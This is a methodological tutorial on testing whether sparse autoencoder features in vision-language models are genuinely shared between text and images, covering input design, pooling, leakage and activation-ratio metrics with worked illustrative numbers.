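# How to measure whether a sparse dictionary feature is shared between text and images

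## What it means for a feature to be shared between text and images

A multimodal feature is a component of a model's internal activity that responds to one concept in both text and images. A dog feature, for example, would fire on the sentence "the dog is asleep" and on a photograph of a sleeping dog. Researchers usually look for such features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that breaks the model's activity into thousands or millions of simpler parts, and then inspect what makes each part fire. If a feature's strongest examples include both dog photographs and dog sentences, it looks shared between text and images. But several different facts about the model could produce this mix, and distinguishing them requires different tests.

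### Activations, dictionaries and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer passes a vector, an ordered list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, to the next, and these vectors are the model's internal activations. A single entry often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore work from the hypothesis that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that a model represents more concepts than the vector has entries by using nearly perpendicular directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) started from this hypothesis in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

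A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find these directions. Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes

z = TopK(Wx + b)

where W and b hold numbers that the SAE learns in training. The expression Wx + b gives one score for every entry in the dictionary. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets all the others to zero, and this is the step that makes the result sparse. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the vector:

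x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here m is the number of entries in the dictionary and c is a learned constant vector. Each entry is a feature (also called an atom, latent, neuron or concept). Feature i has an activation zᵢ, a non-negative number measuring how strongly the feature is present in the input, and a decoder direction dᵢ, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimize the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance ‖x − x̂‖².

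In a toy dictionary with four features and k = 2, an input with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 and −0.1 has activations of 0.9, 0, 0.7 and 0, and its reconstruction is c + 0.9d₁ + 0.7d₃. The second feature counts as silent on this input, even though its score was above zero.

TopK is only one way to get sparsity. Templeton and colleagues used a simpler rule that sets negative scores to zero, and added a penalty on the size of the feature activations to the loss. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or a fragment of one). The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that the training objective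 rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which is a separate goal from recovering some particular structure in the model. A feature therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

### Dual encoders and multimodal language models

A dual encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP has one network for images and another for text. Each network turns its whole input into a single vector, and training pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together in a common space. An SAE trained on these vectors gives each feature one activation per image and one per text.

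A multimodal language model processes image tokens and text tokens in one sequence, so a feature has a separate activation at every token. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore scores each neuron in models such as LLaVA separately on visual tokens and text tokens.

Researchers developed most of the metrics on dual encoders, which place images and texts in different regions of their common space. This separation is known as the modality gap. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found that in CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model, two images or two texts lie closer together on average than an image and a text do. CLIP can still match images to captions because the right caption only has to score higher than the other captions, and an offset common to all captions changes every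 score by the same amount. The gap matters a good deal for an SAE because its dictionary has to reconstruct the offset too, and a feature can respond to the input being an image as easily as to the input containing a dog.

### Four claims behind the word "multimodal"

Someone who calls a dog feature multimodal may be making any of these claims:

1. The feature fires on both modalities.
2. The feature fires on the same concept, dogs, in both.
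3. The model represents dogs along one direction in both.
4. The feature has the same causal role in both: changing it does the same thing to the model's output whether the dog came in as words or as pixels.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails.

A feature can fire equally on images and text without representing a concept common to both. For example, it might fire on one photograph in a hundred, all showing snow, and equally strongly on one sentence in a hundred, all about tax law. Any comparison of average activations would place this feature exactly midway between image and text.

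A model can represent the same concept along different directions for images and text. Suppose a dual encoder places dogs in images along one direction and dogs in text along another, with a cosine of 0.6 between them (about 53 degrees). An SAE might cover both with a single feature whose decoder direction lies halfway between them. Its cosine with each direction is √((1 + 0.6)/2), or about 0.89, which is close enough for the feature to fire on dogs in both images and text. The dictionary would then have one dog feature even though the model has two dog directions. The halfway direction leaves out a fifth of the squared length of each dog direction, and the part left out for images points the opposite way from the part left out for text. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) include this possibility in the artificial test data for *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language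 Embeddings*, where every shared concept has an image component and a text component, and one parameter sets the cosine between them.

A feature can also fire on only one modality even when the model uses the same direction for both. Suppose dog photographs and dog sentences both give a feature a score of 0.4. If the lowest score that survives TopK is typically 0.3 for images and 0.5 for texts, the feature fires on the photographs but not on the sentences. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features that fire on one modality although their directions barely distinguish images from text, and they attribute this to this kind of thresholding. A feature's failure to fire on one modality is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a common direction. A second feature may represent the concept in text, as happens in a split dictionary.

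One direction can also play different causal roles in text and images. Suppose a multimodal language model represents dogs along the same direction on image tokens and on text tokens. When the model processes a story about a dog, its later layers depend on that direction, and removing it makes the model lose track of the animal. When a user asks what animal a photograph shows, the model may identify the dog from other features, such as those for fur or a leash, so that removing the dog direction from the image tokens changes nothing. Activations alone can't reveal this difference. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat features that fire together as weak support for a claim about mechanism, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate support. They also warn that an ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because a model with redundant pathways can do without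 a feature it ordinarily uses.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) shows that some neurons in GPT-J, a text-only language model joined to an image encoder, activate on particular image content, such as horses, and make related words more likely as the next token. To have the same causal role in both modalities, a horse neuron would also have to make those words more likely when the input text mentions a horse. A dual encoder uses its final vectors only for comparison, so a feature's causal role there is limited to its effect on similarity scores.

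### What makes a feature fire and what information it carries

Dhimoïla and colleagues classify features in two ways, by their activation pattern and by the information they carry. A feature is unimodal if it fires on only one modality and bimodal if it fires on both. To decide which, they compare the feature's energy (its average squared activation) on images and on texts, and apply a threshold. A feature is modality-specific if it encodes something particular to one modality, such as cropping artefacts in an image, and cross-modal if it encodes something that helps the model align images with texts.

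It is tempting to treat "bimodal" and "cross-modal" as synonyms. In principle all four combinations can occur, as these invented cases show:

| | Modality-specific information | Cross-modal information |
|---|---|---|
| **Unimodal activation** | Fires only on photographs with cropping artefacts | Fires only on photographs of dogs, while a second feature fires on sentences about dogs |
| **Bimodal activation** | Fires on cropping artefacts in photographs and on capital letters in captions | Fires on dogs in photographs and in sentences |

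Researchers disagree about the top right box. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on four models and found that most features fire almost exclusively on one modality. They then projected image and text vectors onto each feature's direction to test how well it separated the two. A substantial number of directions did little better than guessing, and they concluded that features with unimodal activation often carry cross-modal meaning. Dhimoïla and colleagues studied six dual encoders and attributed the cross-modal information to the bimodal features alone. The unimodal features in their dictionaries account for the modality gap, and deleting them closes the gap without hurting the model's performance.

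The deletion result is stronger evidence about what the features do. A direction that fails to separate images from text need not encode a meaning common to both, and might encode something the model never uses to match them. But Dhimoïla and colleagues trained their dictionaries with an extra term that rewards similar activations on matching images and texts. The two groups therefore examined different features, and each description may be right for its own dictionaries.

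### The first reports

The question first arose for single neurons. A 2005 letter in *Nature* described neurons in the human brain that respond to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, in photographs, drawings and images of the written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP. One neuron in the penultimate layer of CLIP's image network fires on photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, on comics and drawings of the character, and on images of the word "spider". Another fires on the colour yellow and on images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

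Goh and colleagues studied only CLIP's image network, not its text encoder, so "text" in their article means writing that appears inside an image. A neuron that links the look of a word to the look of a spider may never receive a sentence as input. Their results therefore concern something slightly different from a feature shared between text and images, and do not test even the weakest of the four claims.

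The methods relied mostly on visual inspection. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, lists two tools. Feature visualization adjusts an input step by step until it makes the neuron fire as strongly as possible, and dataset examples are the images from a collection that activate the neuron most. After reviewing this kind of material and the English words that most activated each neuron when rendered as images, Goh and colleagues classified 76 percent of a sample of 50 neurons as interpretable. They also measured the specificity of a few neurons, though again only for images. For one that responds to Donald Trump, they labelled about 650 images by hand and found that more than 90 percent of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to him.

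Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet's activations for text alone and found features that also fired on relevant images. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on both written mentions and pictures of the bridge. Since the training included no images, the dictionary can't have learned to combine bridge pictures with bridge sentences, so the overlap has to come from the model. This suggests a common direction for text and images, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. If the model's image direction for the bridge had a cosine of only 0.6 with its text direction, a feature aligned with the text direction would still get 60 percent of its usual score from an equally strong image, and might well fire.

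For text, Templeton and colleagues had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 activations of each feature fitted the proposed description. For images, they had only hand-picked examples, mainly from Wikimedia Commons. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to naming features after their strongest examples even for text, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the "Golden Gate Bridge feature" is active. The objection has more force for hand-picked pictures. Bridge photographs that activate a feature don't show how many other bridge photographs fail to activate it, or how many photographs of other things do. To find out, researchers need rates and averages over a set of inputs that they fixed before looking at the activations.

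## Choosing the test inputs

A feature can look shared between text and images on one set of inputs and specific to images on another. Most researchers use caption pairs, which are photographs with captions from people or websites. A matched concept set is smaller and takes more work to build. It consists of images and texts that contain a chosen concept, plus comparable images and texts that don't. Caption pairs are better for screening a whole dictionary because the same pairs work for every feature and nobody has to name a concept in advance, but a claim about a particular feature needs a matched set.

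### What captions leave out

Two collections supply many of the pairs. COCO contains everyday photographs with captions by human annotators, and Papadimitriou and colleagues took the 600,000 vectors for their study from it. CC3M contains about three million web images with tidied versions of the descriptions from their websites. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors for about 2.9 million CC3M pairs, then measured how far each feature leaned towards images or text on about 15,000 pairs from a separate part of the collection.

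A caption mentions only some of what its photograph shows. Suppose a collection of captioned photographs has 100 that contain a dog, but only 60 of their captions mention it. A perfect dog feature would fire on all 100 photographs and on those 60 captions, so in 40 pairs it would correctly fire on the image alone. If all 100 captions mentioned the dog, a feature that missed 40 percent of the mentions of dogs in captions would produce the same counts. Distinguishing the two cases requires reading the captions.

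Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, build the opposite assumption into their model of a dual encoder. They write the vector x of an image and the vector y of its caption as

x = z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + … + zₙφₙ

y = z₁ψ₁ + z₂ψ₂ + … + zₙψₙ

where φᵢ and ψᵢ are the image direction and the text direction of concept i, and zᵢ is the concept's strength. The directions may differ, but the strengths are the same in both lines, so the caption has to contain everything that the image contains. This lets them match an image feature to a text feature by checking whether the two rise and fall together across pairs. For one pair of features that both respond to baseball, the correlation was 0.67.

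How high could such a correlation go? In the illustrative collection above, take one perfect dog feature for photographs and another for captions, each either on or off. The first fires on 10 percent of the pairs and the second on 6 percent, always together with the first, so their correlation is

r = (0.06 − 0.1 × 0.06) / √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.76

r is well below 1 even though neither feature makes a mistake. The 0.67 for baseball could therefore mean that the two features differ somewhat in meaning, or only that many captions of baseball photographs don't mention baseball.

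Captions also contain things that no photograph shows. Among CLIP's own output coordinates, Yan and colleagues found one that responded most to captions expressing strong emotion, with words such as "never" and "terrifying", while the images that activated it most had no clear pattern. CC3M's makers also replaced specific names in captions with more general terms, so a photograph of a famous singer may come with a caption about "an artist". A feature for that singer would then fire on the photograph and correctly not fire on the caption.

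Captions often leave out things their images show, and one way to avoid this problem is to stop matching each image with its own caption. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) do this in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*. They collect every image and every text in a validation set that makes a feature fire, then use a second, independent encoder to measure how similar the images are to the texts. If a photograph's caption doesn't mention the dog in it, the test still works, because texts about dogs can come from anywhere in the set. The drawback is that the test relies on the second encoder to determine whether images and texts share a concept, so that encoder's mistakes affect the score.

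### Building a matched concept set

The simplest matched set is a list of classes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports a test with such a list on the multimodal language model LLaVA 1.5. The researchers took images and text for the same class in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by subject, and compared the 1 percent of features that each activated most strongly. The two groups of features overlapped for most of the classes they examined, a result they present as preliminary. Overlap alone is weak evidence because some features may be active for any animal or any photographed object, and ruling this out requires inputs without the concept.

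A better set starts with a written definition of the concept. For dogs, the researcher has to decide whether to count wolves, toy dogs, cartoon dogs, a dog's tail at the edge of the frame, or a sentence about barking heard through a wall. The answers matter less than writing them down before looking at the activations. A researcher who decides afterwards will be tempted to count a wolf as a dog because it activated the feature, and to throw out a poodle because it didn't.

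The positive examples should vary in everything except the concept. Photographs of dogs should vary in breed, distance, background and lighting. Sentences should vary in wording, because a feature may respond to some phrasings and not others. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that an image feature for surfboards in their dictionaries was linked to a cluster of text features for related descriptions, so a set built from one stock phrase could have missed most of them. Some sentences should describe a dog without using the word "dog", as in "the spaniel shook itself dry" or "he wagged his tail and dropped the ball at her feet", to identify features that respond only to the word.

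The negatives need at least as much care as the positives. Random photographs and sentences are too easy, because a feature for fur, or for animals in general, separates dogs from office furniture and tax forms almost perfectly. Better negatives are near misses, which share as much as possible with the positives but lack the concept. These might be photographs of wolves, cats, and a park with a leash on a bench but no dog, or sentences like "the cat shook itself dry" and "she bought a hot dog at the station". The negatives should also match the positives in general character. If all the dog photographs are outdoors and all the others indoors, a feature for grass will look like a dog feature. Photographs with legible writing also need a label, so that researchers can exclude them from later tests.

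The source of the examples also matters. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a matched set of text and images for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The text was stories from three language models. The images were two collections of real faces, a set of synthetic portraits and a set of synthetic scenes that evoke the emotions. For each source, the researchers averaged a model's activations for each emotion and, after some corrections, obtained one direction per emotion. They did not use a sparse dictionary. They then compared the pattern of similarities among the six directions between sources, on a scale where 1 means that two patterns agree perfectly.

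Median agreement was 0.95 when only the model changed, but fell to 0.66 when only the source changed. For example, in one face collection, RAF-DB, disgust lay closer to happiness and fear closer to anger, while in the other, AffectNet, disgust lay near anger and fear near surprise. A study that compared stories only with RAF-DB faces might have mistaken a peculiarity of that collection for a difference between text and images. Using two or more sources per modality makes it possible to check for this, because a difference between modalities should exceed the differences within each one.

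The test inputs should not include any data used to train the dictionary. An SAE can pick up quirks of its training examples, and a feature that fits those quirks will look more consistent on those examples than on new ones. Yan et al. and Kaushik et al. scored features on held-out data, whereas Lee et al. computed their correlations on the training set. The mix of images and texts in the training data can also affect the result, and holding out data does not correct for this.

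Searching the dictionary for the best dog feature causes a less obvious kind of overfitting. If five of ten inputs contain dogs, a feature that fires at random on half of all inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on exactly those five. A dictionary with 10,000 such features would contain about ten that look perfect. Real features fire much less often, but the best-scoring feature in a large search will still tend to look better than it is. Using one part of the matched set to choose the feature and the other to score it avoids this problem.

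The set doesn't have to be enormous. If a feature fires on 80 of 100 dog photographs, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 72 to 88 percent. If it fires on 16 of 20, the interval is about 62 to 98 percent, which is too wide to distinguish a mediocre feature from an excellent one. These intervals assume that the photographs are independent, and a hundred frames of the same dog would give far less information than photographs of a hundred different dogs.

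### From many tokens to one number

With a dual encoder, a feature has one activation for a photograph of a zebra and one for the text "a zebra in the savannah", an example from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025).

A multimodal language model may turn the photograph into several hundred tokens and the sentence into ten. Somebody has to reduce these to one number per input, which researchers call pooling. Maximum pooling takes the largest activation on any token, and mean pooling takes the average over all of them. Any-token pooling asks only whether the feature fires at least once. Here is one photograph and one sentence, with illustrative activations:

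| | Dog photo, 500 tokens | Dog sentence, 10 tokens | Apparent leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.0 on one token, 1.0 on 19 others | 2.0 on one token, 1.0 on another | |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 2.0 | Towards the image |
| Mean | 22/500 = 0.044 | 3/10 = 0.3 | Towards the text, about 7 to 1 |
| Any token | Yes | Yes | None |

All three results come from the same activations. The mean is small for the photograph mainly because 480 tokens show grass and sky. A close-up of the same dog would have a larger mean, and adding a clause about the weather to the sentence would lower the sentence's mean. Mean pooling therefore depends on how much of the input the concept occupies as well as how strongly the feature responds, which makes it a poor way to compare photographs with sentences.

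Any-token pooling has the opposite fault, because a longer input gives a feature more chances to fire by accident. Suppose a feature fires by accident on one token in a thousand, independently each time. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 percent, for a sentence of 10 tokens, and 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent, for a photograph of 500 tokens. Maximum pooling has a milder form of the same problem, since the largest of 500 activations tends to exceed the largest of 10.

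A researcher can use the negatives to correct for this. After taking the maximum for every input, they can set separate thresholds for photographs and sentences so that, say, only 5 of 100 dogless photographs and 5 of 100 dogless sentences exceed their own threshold. The shares of dog photographs and dog sentences that exceed their thresholds are then comparable, because both tests have the same false positive rate.

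Another option is to equalize the number of tokens. In *Through the LENS*, a 2026 study of two multimodal language models, Kachko, Lapid and colleagues noted that image tokens usually outnumber text tokens about tenfold. To stop images from dominating the data for their decomposition, which uses clusters of activations instead of an SAE's single directions, they drew equal numbers of image and text tokens from every caption pair in CC3M, at most ten per modality. This sampling works well for building a decomposition, but it would be a mistake when testing whether a photograph activates a dog feature. If the feature fires on 20 of the photograph's 500 tokens, a random sample of ten misses all 20 about two times in three.

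Looking only at the tokens that cover the dog works better with some image encoders than with others. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a multimodal language model so that its image tokens would fit an existing SAE for text. They took strongly active features whose labels matched an object in the photograph, and checked whether the token with the highest activation lay inside the object's bounding box. It did 93 percent of the time with an encoder called DINOv2, but only 20 percent of the time with CLIP's image encoder (both with the smallest language model they tried). With CLIP, a "cat" feature might peak on a patch of background, so pooling inside the box would often miss the strongest response. Maximum pooling over the whole photograph still includes it.

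The feature also has to be computed on each token before pooling, because averaging the model's activation vectors first can erase it. Suppose an SAE sets negative scores to zero, and a feature scores 1.0 on 20 image tokens and −0.2 on the other 480. Its average activation is 20/500 = 0.04. Averaging the vectors first gives a score of (20 − 96)/500 = −0.152, which the SAE sets to zero. Xing and colleagues could safely average first, over all image tokens and over story tokens from the fiftieth onwards, because they were estimating directions and applied no threshold.

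### When an image leaks into the text

Most language models use causal attention, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. If the prompt is a photograph of a dog followed by "What is in this picture?", the word "picture" can carry information about the dog. A dog feature may fire there, and a program that sorts activations by token type will record a response to text, even though the question doesn't mention a dog.

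*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how early this happens in LLaVA-Next, a multimodal language model. The researchers set all image tokens to zero at one layer and had another model rate the coherence of the resulting description. This ruined the description in the early layers but had almost no effect after layer 12, which suggests that the text tokens already contained the necessary image information by then. Coherence is an imprecise measure, since a fluent description of the wrong scene could also score well. But adding a concept's direction to the image tokens also changed the output less in deeper layers, which supports the same interpretation.

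Leakage also complicates Rajaram and colleagues' finding that the share of multimodal features rises in later layers, which they take as evidence that the model's representations become increasingly shared. Human raters described the images and the texts that activated each feature, and called the feature multimodal if the two descriptions matched. The texts, however, came from a collection of captioned images. If the model processed each caption after its image, a feature could fire on caption tokens because of the image, and this would happen more often in later layers, where image information has already moved into the text tokens.

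The remedy is to run the two modalities separately. The researcher gives the model each sentence without an image and pools over the sentence's own tokens, excluding any fixed instructions around it. Each photograph is paired with a neutral prompt such as "Describe this picture", and the researcher pools over the image tokens alone. "What breed is this?" would be a bad prompt because it hints at the concept. If the photograph comes before the prompt, causal attention prevents the prompt from affecting the image tokens. In models that let image tokens draw on later text, only the neutral wording keeps the prompt from introducing the concept.

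A model that usually receives images may behave differently without one. If this is a concern, the experimenter can put the same plain grey square before every sentence. Any difference between dog sentences and other sentences must then come from the words.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, show how much the prompt can matter. They looked for features involved in spatial reasoning by comparing how often each feature fired on tokens from spatial and ordinary questions about images. A feature that responds to the words "left of" would pass this test without using the image, so the researchers replaced the questions with neutral prompts, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", and kept the images. About 60 percent of the candidate features still fired. This prompt still hints at spatial arrangement, so some of these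 features may be responding partly to the wording.

They also kept the text and changed the image, and average activations fell in all three areas they studied. The same method can measure leakage directly. For example, if a dog feature averages 1.2 on the tokens of "Describe this picture" after dog photographs and 0.1 after other photographs (again illustrative numbers), the difference of 1.1 comes from the images, because the words are identical.

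Batra and colleagues study such activity on text tokens. They trained their main dictionaries only on text tokens, reasoning that multimodal abilities emerge when those tokens draw on the image. This activity shows that a feature carries visual information at a text position, but not whether a sentence about a dog would activate the feature without an image.

### A running example with four features

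The rest of the tests use one matched set: 100 dog photos, 100 other photos, 100 dog sentences and 100 other sentences. A few photos in each group contain writing, and some of the dog sentences describe a dog without using the word "dog". The other photos include wolves, cats and empty parks, and the other sentences include ones about cats, hot dogs and tax law. The dictionary was not trained on any of the 400 inputs. In a multimodal language model, each input is run separately.

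Four invented features respond to this set in different ways. Feature A responds to dogs in both modalities. Feature B responds to dogs in photos and to tax law in text. Feature C responds to the word "dog", whether someone typed it or it appears in a picture. Feature D responds to dogs in photos only, while a separate feature in the same dictionary, its text counterpart, responds to dogs in sentences. In the ideal case, they fire as follows:

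| Feature | Dog photos | Other photos | Dog sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | No | Only those about tax law |
| C | Only with "dog" written in the picture | Only with "dog" written in the picture | Only those with the word "dog" | Only those with the word "dog", such as "hot dog" |
| D | Yes | No | No, but its text counterpart fires | No |

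Poorly chosen inputs would hide most of these differences. Without the tax sentences, B would look like an image-only feature. If every dog sentence contained the word "dog" and no other sentence did, C would respond to text exactly as A does.

Feature D resembles the two baseball features that Lee and colleagues found in CLIP, a real model. One responds to baseball in images and the other to baseball in text, and the cosine between their directions is only 0.58. Those features come from two separate SAEs, one for each modality, whereas D and its counterpart are in the same dictionary.

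## Computing an activation ratio

The simplest numerical test compares how active a feature is on images with how active it is on text. It tests only the weakest of the four claims, that the feature fires on both modalities, but it needs no labels, so researchers can run it on every feature in a dictionary. The result depends on several seemingly minor choices, some of which can make the same feature look like an image feature, a balanced feature or a text feature.

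### Averages, squares and firing rates

Papadimitriou and colleagues define a feature's modality score as

modality score = E_image[z] / (E_image[z] + E_text[z])

where E_image[z] is the feature's average activation over all images, including those on which it is silent, and E_text[z] is the same average over all texts. A score of 1 means that the feature fires only on images, 0 that it fires only on text, and 0.5 that its average activation is the same for both. In a multimodal language model, z is the pooled activation for a whole photo or sentence, so a photo with 500 tokens counts once.

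An average activation mixes how often a feature fires with how strongly it fires. Dhimoïla and colleagues change the mixture by squaring the activations first:

squared modality score = E_image[z²] / (E_image[z²] + E_text[z²])

They call E[z²] the feature's energy, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues use that word for the plain average E[z].

The choice matters whenever a feature fires often but weakly in one modality and rarely but strongly in the other. Here is an illustrative feature that fires on 10 percent of images with an activation of 3.0, and on 30 percent of texts with an activation of 1.0:

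| Quantity compared | Images | Texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Average activation | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.50 |
| Average squared activation | 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.75 |

The same feature can lean towards text, towards neither, or towards images, depending on whether the ratio uses firing rates, average activations, or average squared activations. All three calculations are correct. The firing rate most directly measures whether the feature fires on both modalities, but it counts a weak activation the same as a strong one. The average activation measures how far the feature moves the reconstruction. If its decoder direction has length 1, an activation of 3.0 moves the reconstruction by a distance of 3.0. The average squared activation has the same units as the reconstruction loss, so it is a natural choice for measuring how much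 of the model's activity a feature explains. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose it because they assume that a shared concept has equal energy in both modalities, an assumption they also use in training.

Squaring the activations makes one image with an activation of 10 count as much as a hundred images with an activation of 1, so a few unusual inputs can largely determine the score. It is safest to publish the firing rate, average activation and average squared activation for each modality, so that readers can compute whichever score they need.

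### One ratio per pair

Yan and colleagues use a different formula, which they call the Modality Dominance Score. For feature d and M image–caption pairs, it is

R(d) = (1/M) × Σᵢ |z_img,i(d)| / (|z_img,i(d)| + |z_txt,i(d)|)

where z_img,i(d) is the feature's value on the image in pair i, and z_txt,i(d) is its value on the caption. The vertical bars remove any minus sign. SAE activations are never negative, but the score also has to work for CLIP's own output coordinates, which can be. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, an earlier paper on the same score, print the formula without the bars. A coordinate with a value of 0.3 on an image and −0.2 on its caption would then get a ratio of 0.3/0.1 = 3, which makes no sense as a share. With the bars, the ratio is 0.6.

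The Modality Dominance Score computes a ratio for every pair and averages the ratios. The modality score averages the activations and computes one ratio at the end. Four illustrative pairs show the difference:

| | Image | Caption | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Pair 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Pair 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Pair 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

The average of the ratios is 1.65/4, or 0.41, which suggests that the feature leans towards text, but the ratio of the averages is 10.5/16, or 0.66, which suggests that it leans towards images. The modality score is the second measure, and it equals an average of the four ratios weighted by each pair's total activation. Pair 1 has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 2 each. The Modality Dominance Score weights all pairs equally, so weak background activity affects it more.

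Sparse features cause a bigger problem. In the SAE that Yan and colleagues trained on CLIP, at most 32 of 1,024 features are active on any one input, so the typical feature is silent on about 97 percent of images and 97 percent of captions. If it is silent on both halves of a pair, the ratio is 0/0. The paper gives no rule for such pairs, and the choice can change the result completely. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 100 images and on none of their captions:

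- Skipping the 90 silent pairs gives a score of 1.00.
- Counting each silent pair as 0.5 gives (10 + 45)/100 = 0.55.
- Adding a tiny constant to the denominator, a common programming trick to avoid dividing by zero, turns each silent pair into a 0 and gives a score of 0.10.

Only the first rule shows that the feature fires on images and not on text. Anyone who uses the Modality Dominance Score on an SAE should skip the silent pairs and report that they did.

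With that rule, incomplete captions also shift the Modality Dominance Score more than the modality score. The perfect dog feature from the previous section fires on 100 dog photographs and on the 60 captions that mention the dog. If it fires equally strongly on all of them, its modality score is 100/160, or 0.63, and its Modality Dominance Score is (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 1)/100, or 0.70.

The pairwise ratios contain information that the modality score lacks. Shuffling the captions among the images usually changes the ratios but leaves the modality score unchanged. If a feature fires equally on both halves of every pair, all its ratios are 0.5. If a feature fires on dog photographs and on unrelated captions about tax law, its ratios are a mixture of zeros and ones, which could also average 0.5. Averaging the ratios discards this difference, which a histogram would show.

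### Unequal samples and unequal scales

COCO has about five captions for every photograph. Suppose a feature's average activation is 0.1 per photograph and 0.1 per caption. If a program sums the activations over each photograph's captions, it will get 0.1 for images and 0.5 for text, for a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17. Dividing the text figure by five gives the correct score of 0.50.

If 0.5 were already the average per caption, the same correction would be a mistake, because the feature would be five times as active on text and dividing by five would hide that difference. It is easier to average within each modality or to draw equal numbers of images and captions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* samples COCO's images and captions equally before computing modality scores.

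The two modalities can also differ in scale. If a model's image vectors are longer than its text vectors, every feature may have larger activations on images, which would shift scores across the whole dictionary toward images. For example, a feature that averages 0.4 on images and 0.2 on text has a score of 0.67. If the activations of all features add up to 8.0 on a typical image and 4.0 on a typical text, this feature accounts for 5 percent of the total in each modality. Dividing each average by its modality's total before computing the score would give 0.50.

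The raw score compares the feature's absolute activity on images and text, while the adjusted score first divides by the total activity in each modality, so it compares shares. Which score to use depends on the question. Dhimoïla and colleagues use shares to compare how energy is distributed over the two modalities, but compute the modality score from the raw energies. Yan and colleagues tried normalizing the image and text vectors first and found that it made little difference, probably because CLIP's encoders already normalize them. That result may not carry over to a multimodal language model, whose image and text vectors can have quite different sizes.

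### Dead and rare features

A dead feature never fires on the test data, so its score is 0/0. Yan and colleagues removed dead features before computing their scores. Leaving them in can badly distort a histogram, because the tiny constant that prevents division by zero gives each one a score of 0. A dictionary with many dead features would seem to have many text features.

The ratio is less reliable for rare features. Suppose a feature is equally likely to fire on images and on text, but fires only three times in the whole test set. There is a 1 in 4 chance that all three are in the same modality, which gives the feature a score of exactly 0 or 1. If it fires only once, an extreme score is certain. Chance may therefore explain part of any pile-up at the two ends of a histogram of scores.

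Bootstrap intervals show how large this effect is. The researcher resamples the images with replacement, keeping the sample size the same, does the same for the texts, and recomputes the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. If the inputs come in pairs, the researcher has to resample whole pairs, keeping each COCO photograph with all its captions. In a multimodal language model, the researcher has to resample whole photos and sentences instead of tokens, because the tokens within one input aren't independent.

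For a feature that is equally strong whenever it fires and has a score of 0.50, the interval is roughly:

| Total number of firings | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 to 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 to 0.53 |

If the activations vary in strength, the intervals are wider, especially for the squared score.

The bootstrap fails for features that never fire in one of the modalities. Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 200 photos and none of 200 sentences. Every new sample of sentences also contains no firings, so every recomputed score is 1 and the interval has no width. This looks like certainty, but a feature that fires on 1.5 percent of sentences would still have about a 5 percent chance of missing all 200. At that rate, and with equal strength in both modalities, the score would be 0.05/(0.05 + 0.015), or 0.77. A report of "1.00" for such a feature should come with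 the number of firings and an upper limit on the rate for text. (When there are no firings in n independent inputs, 3/n is a good approximation to the 95 percent limit.)

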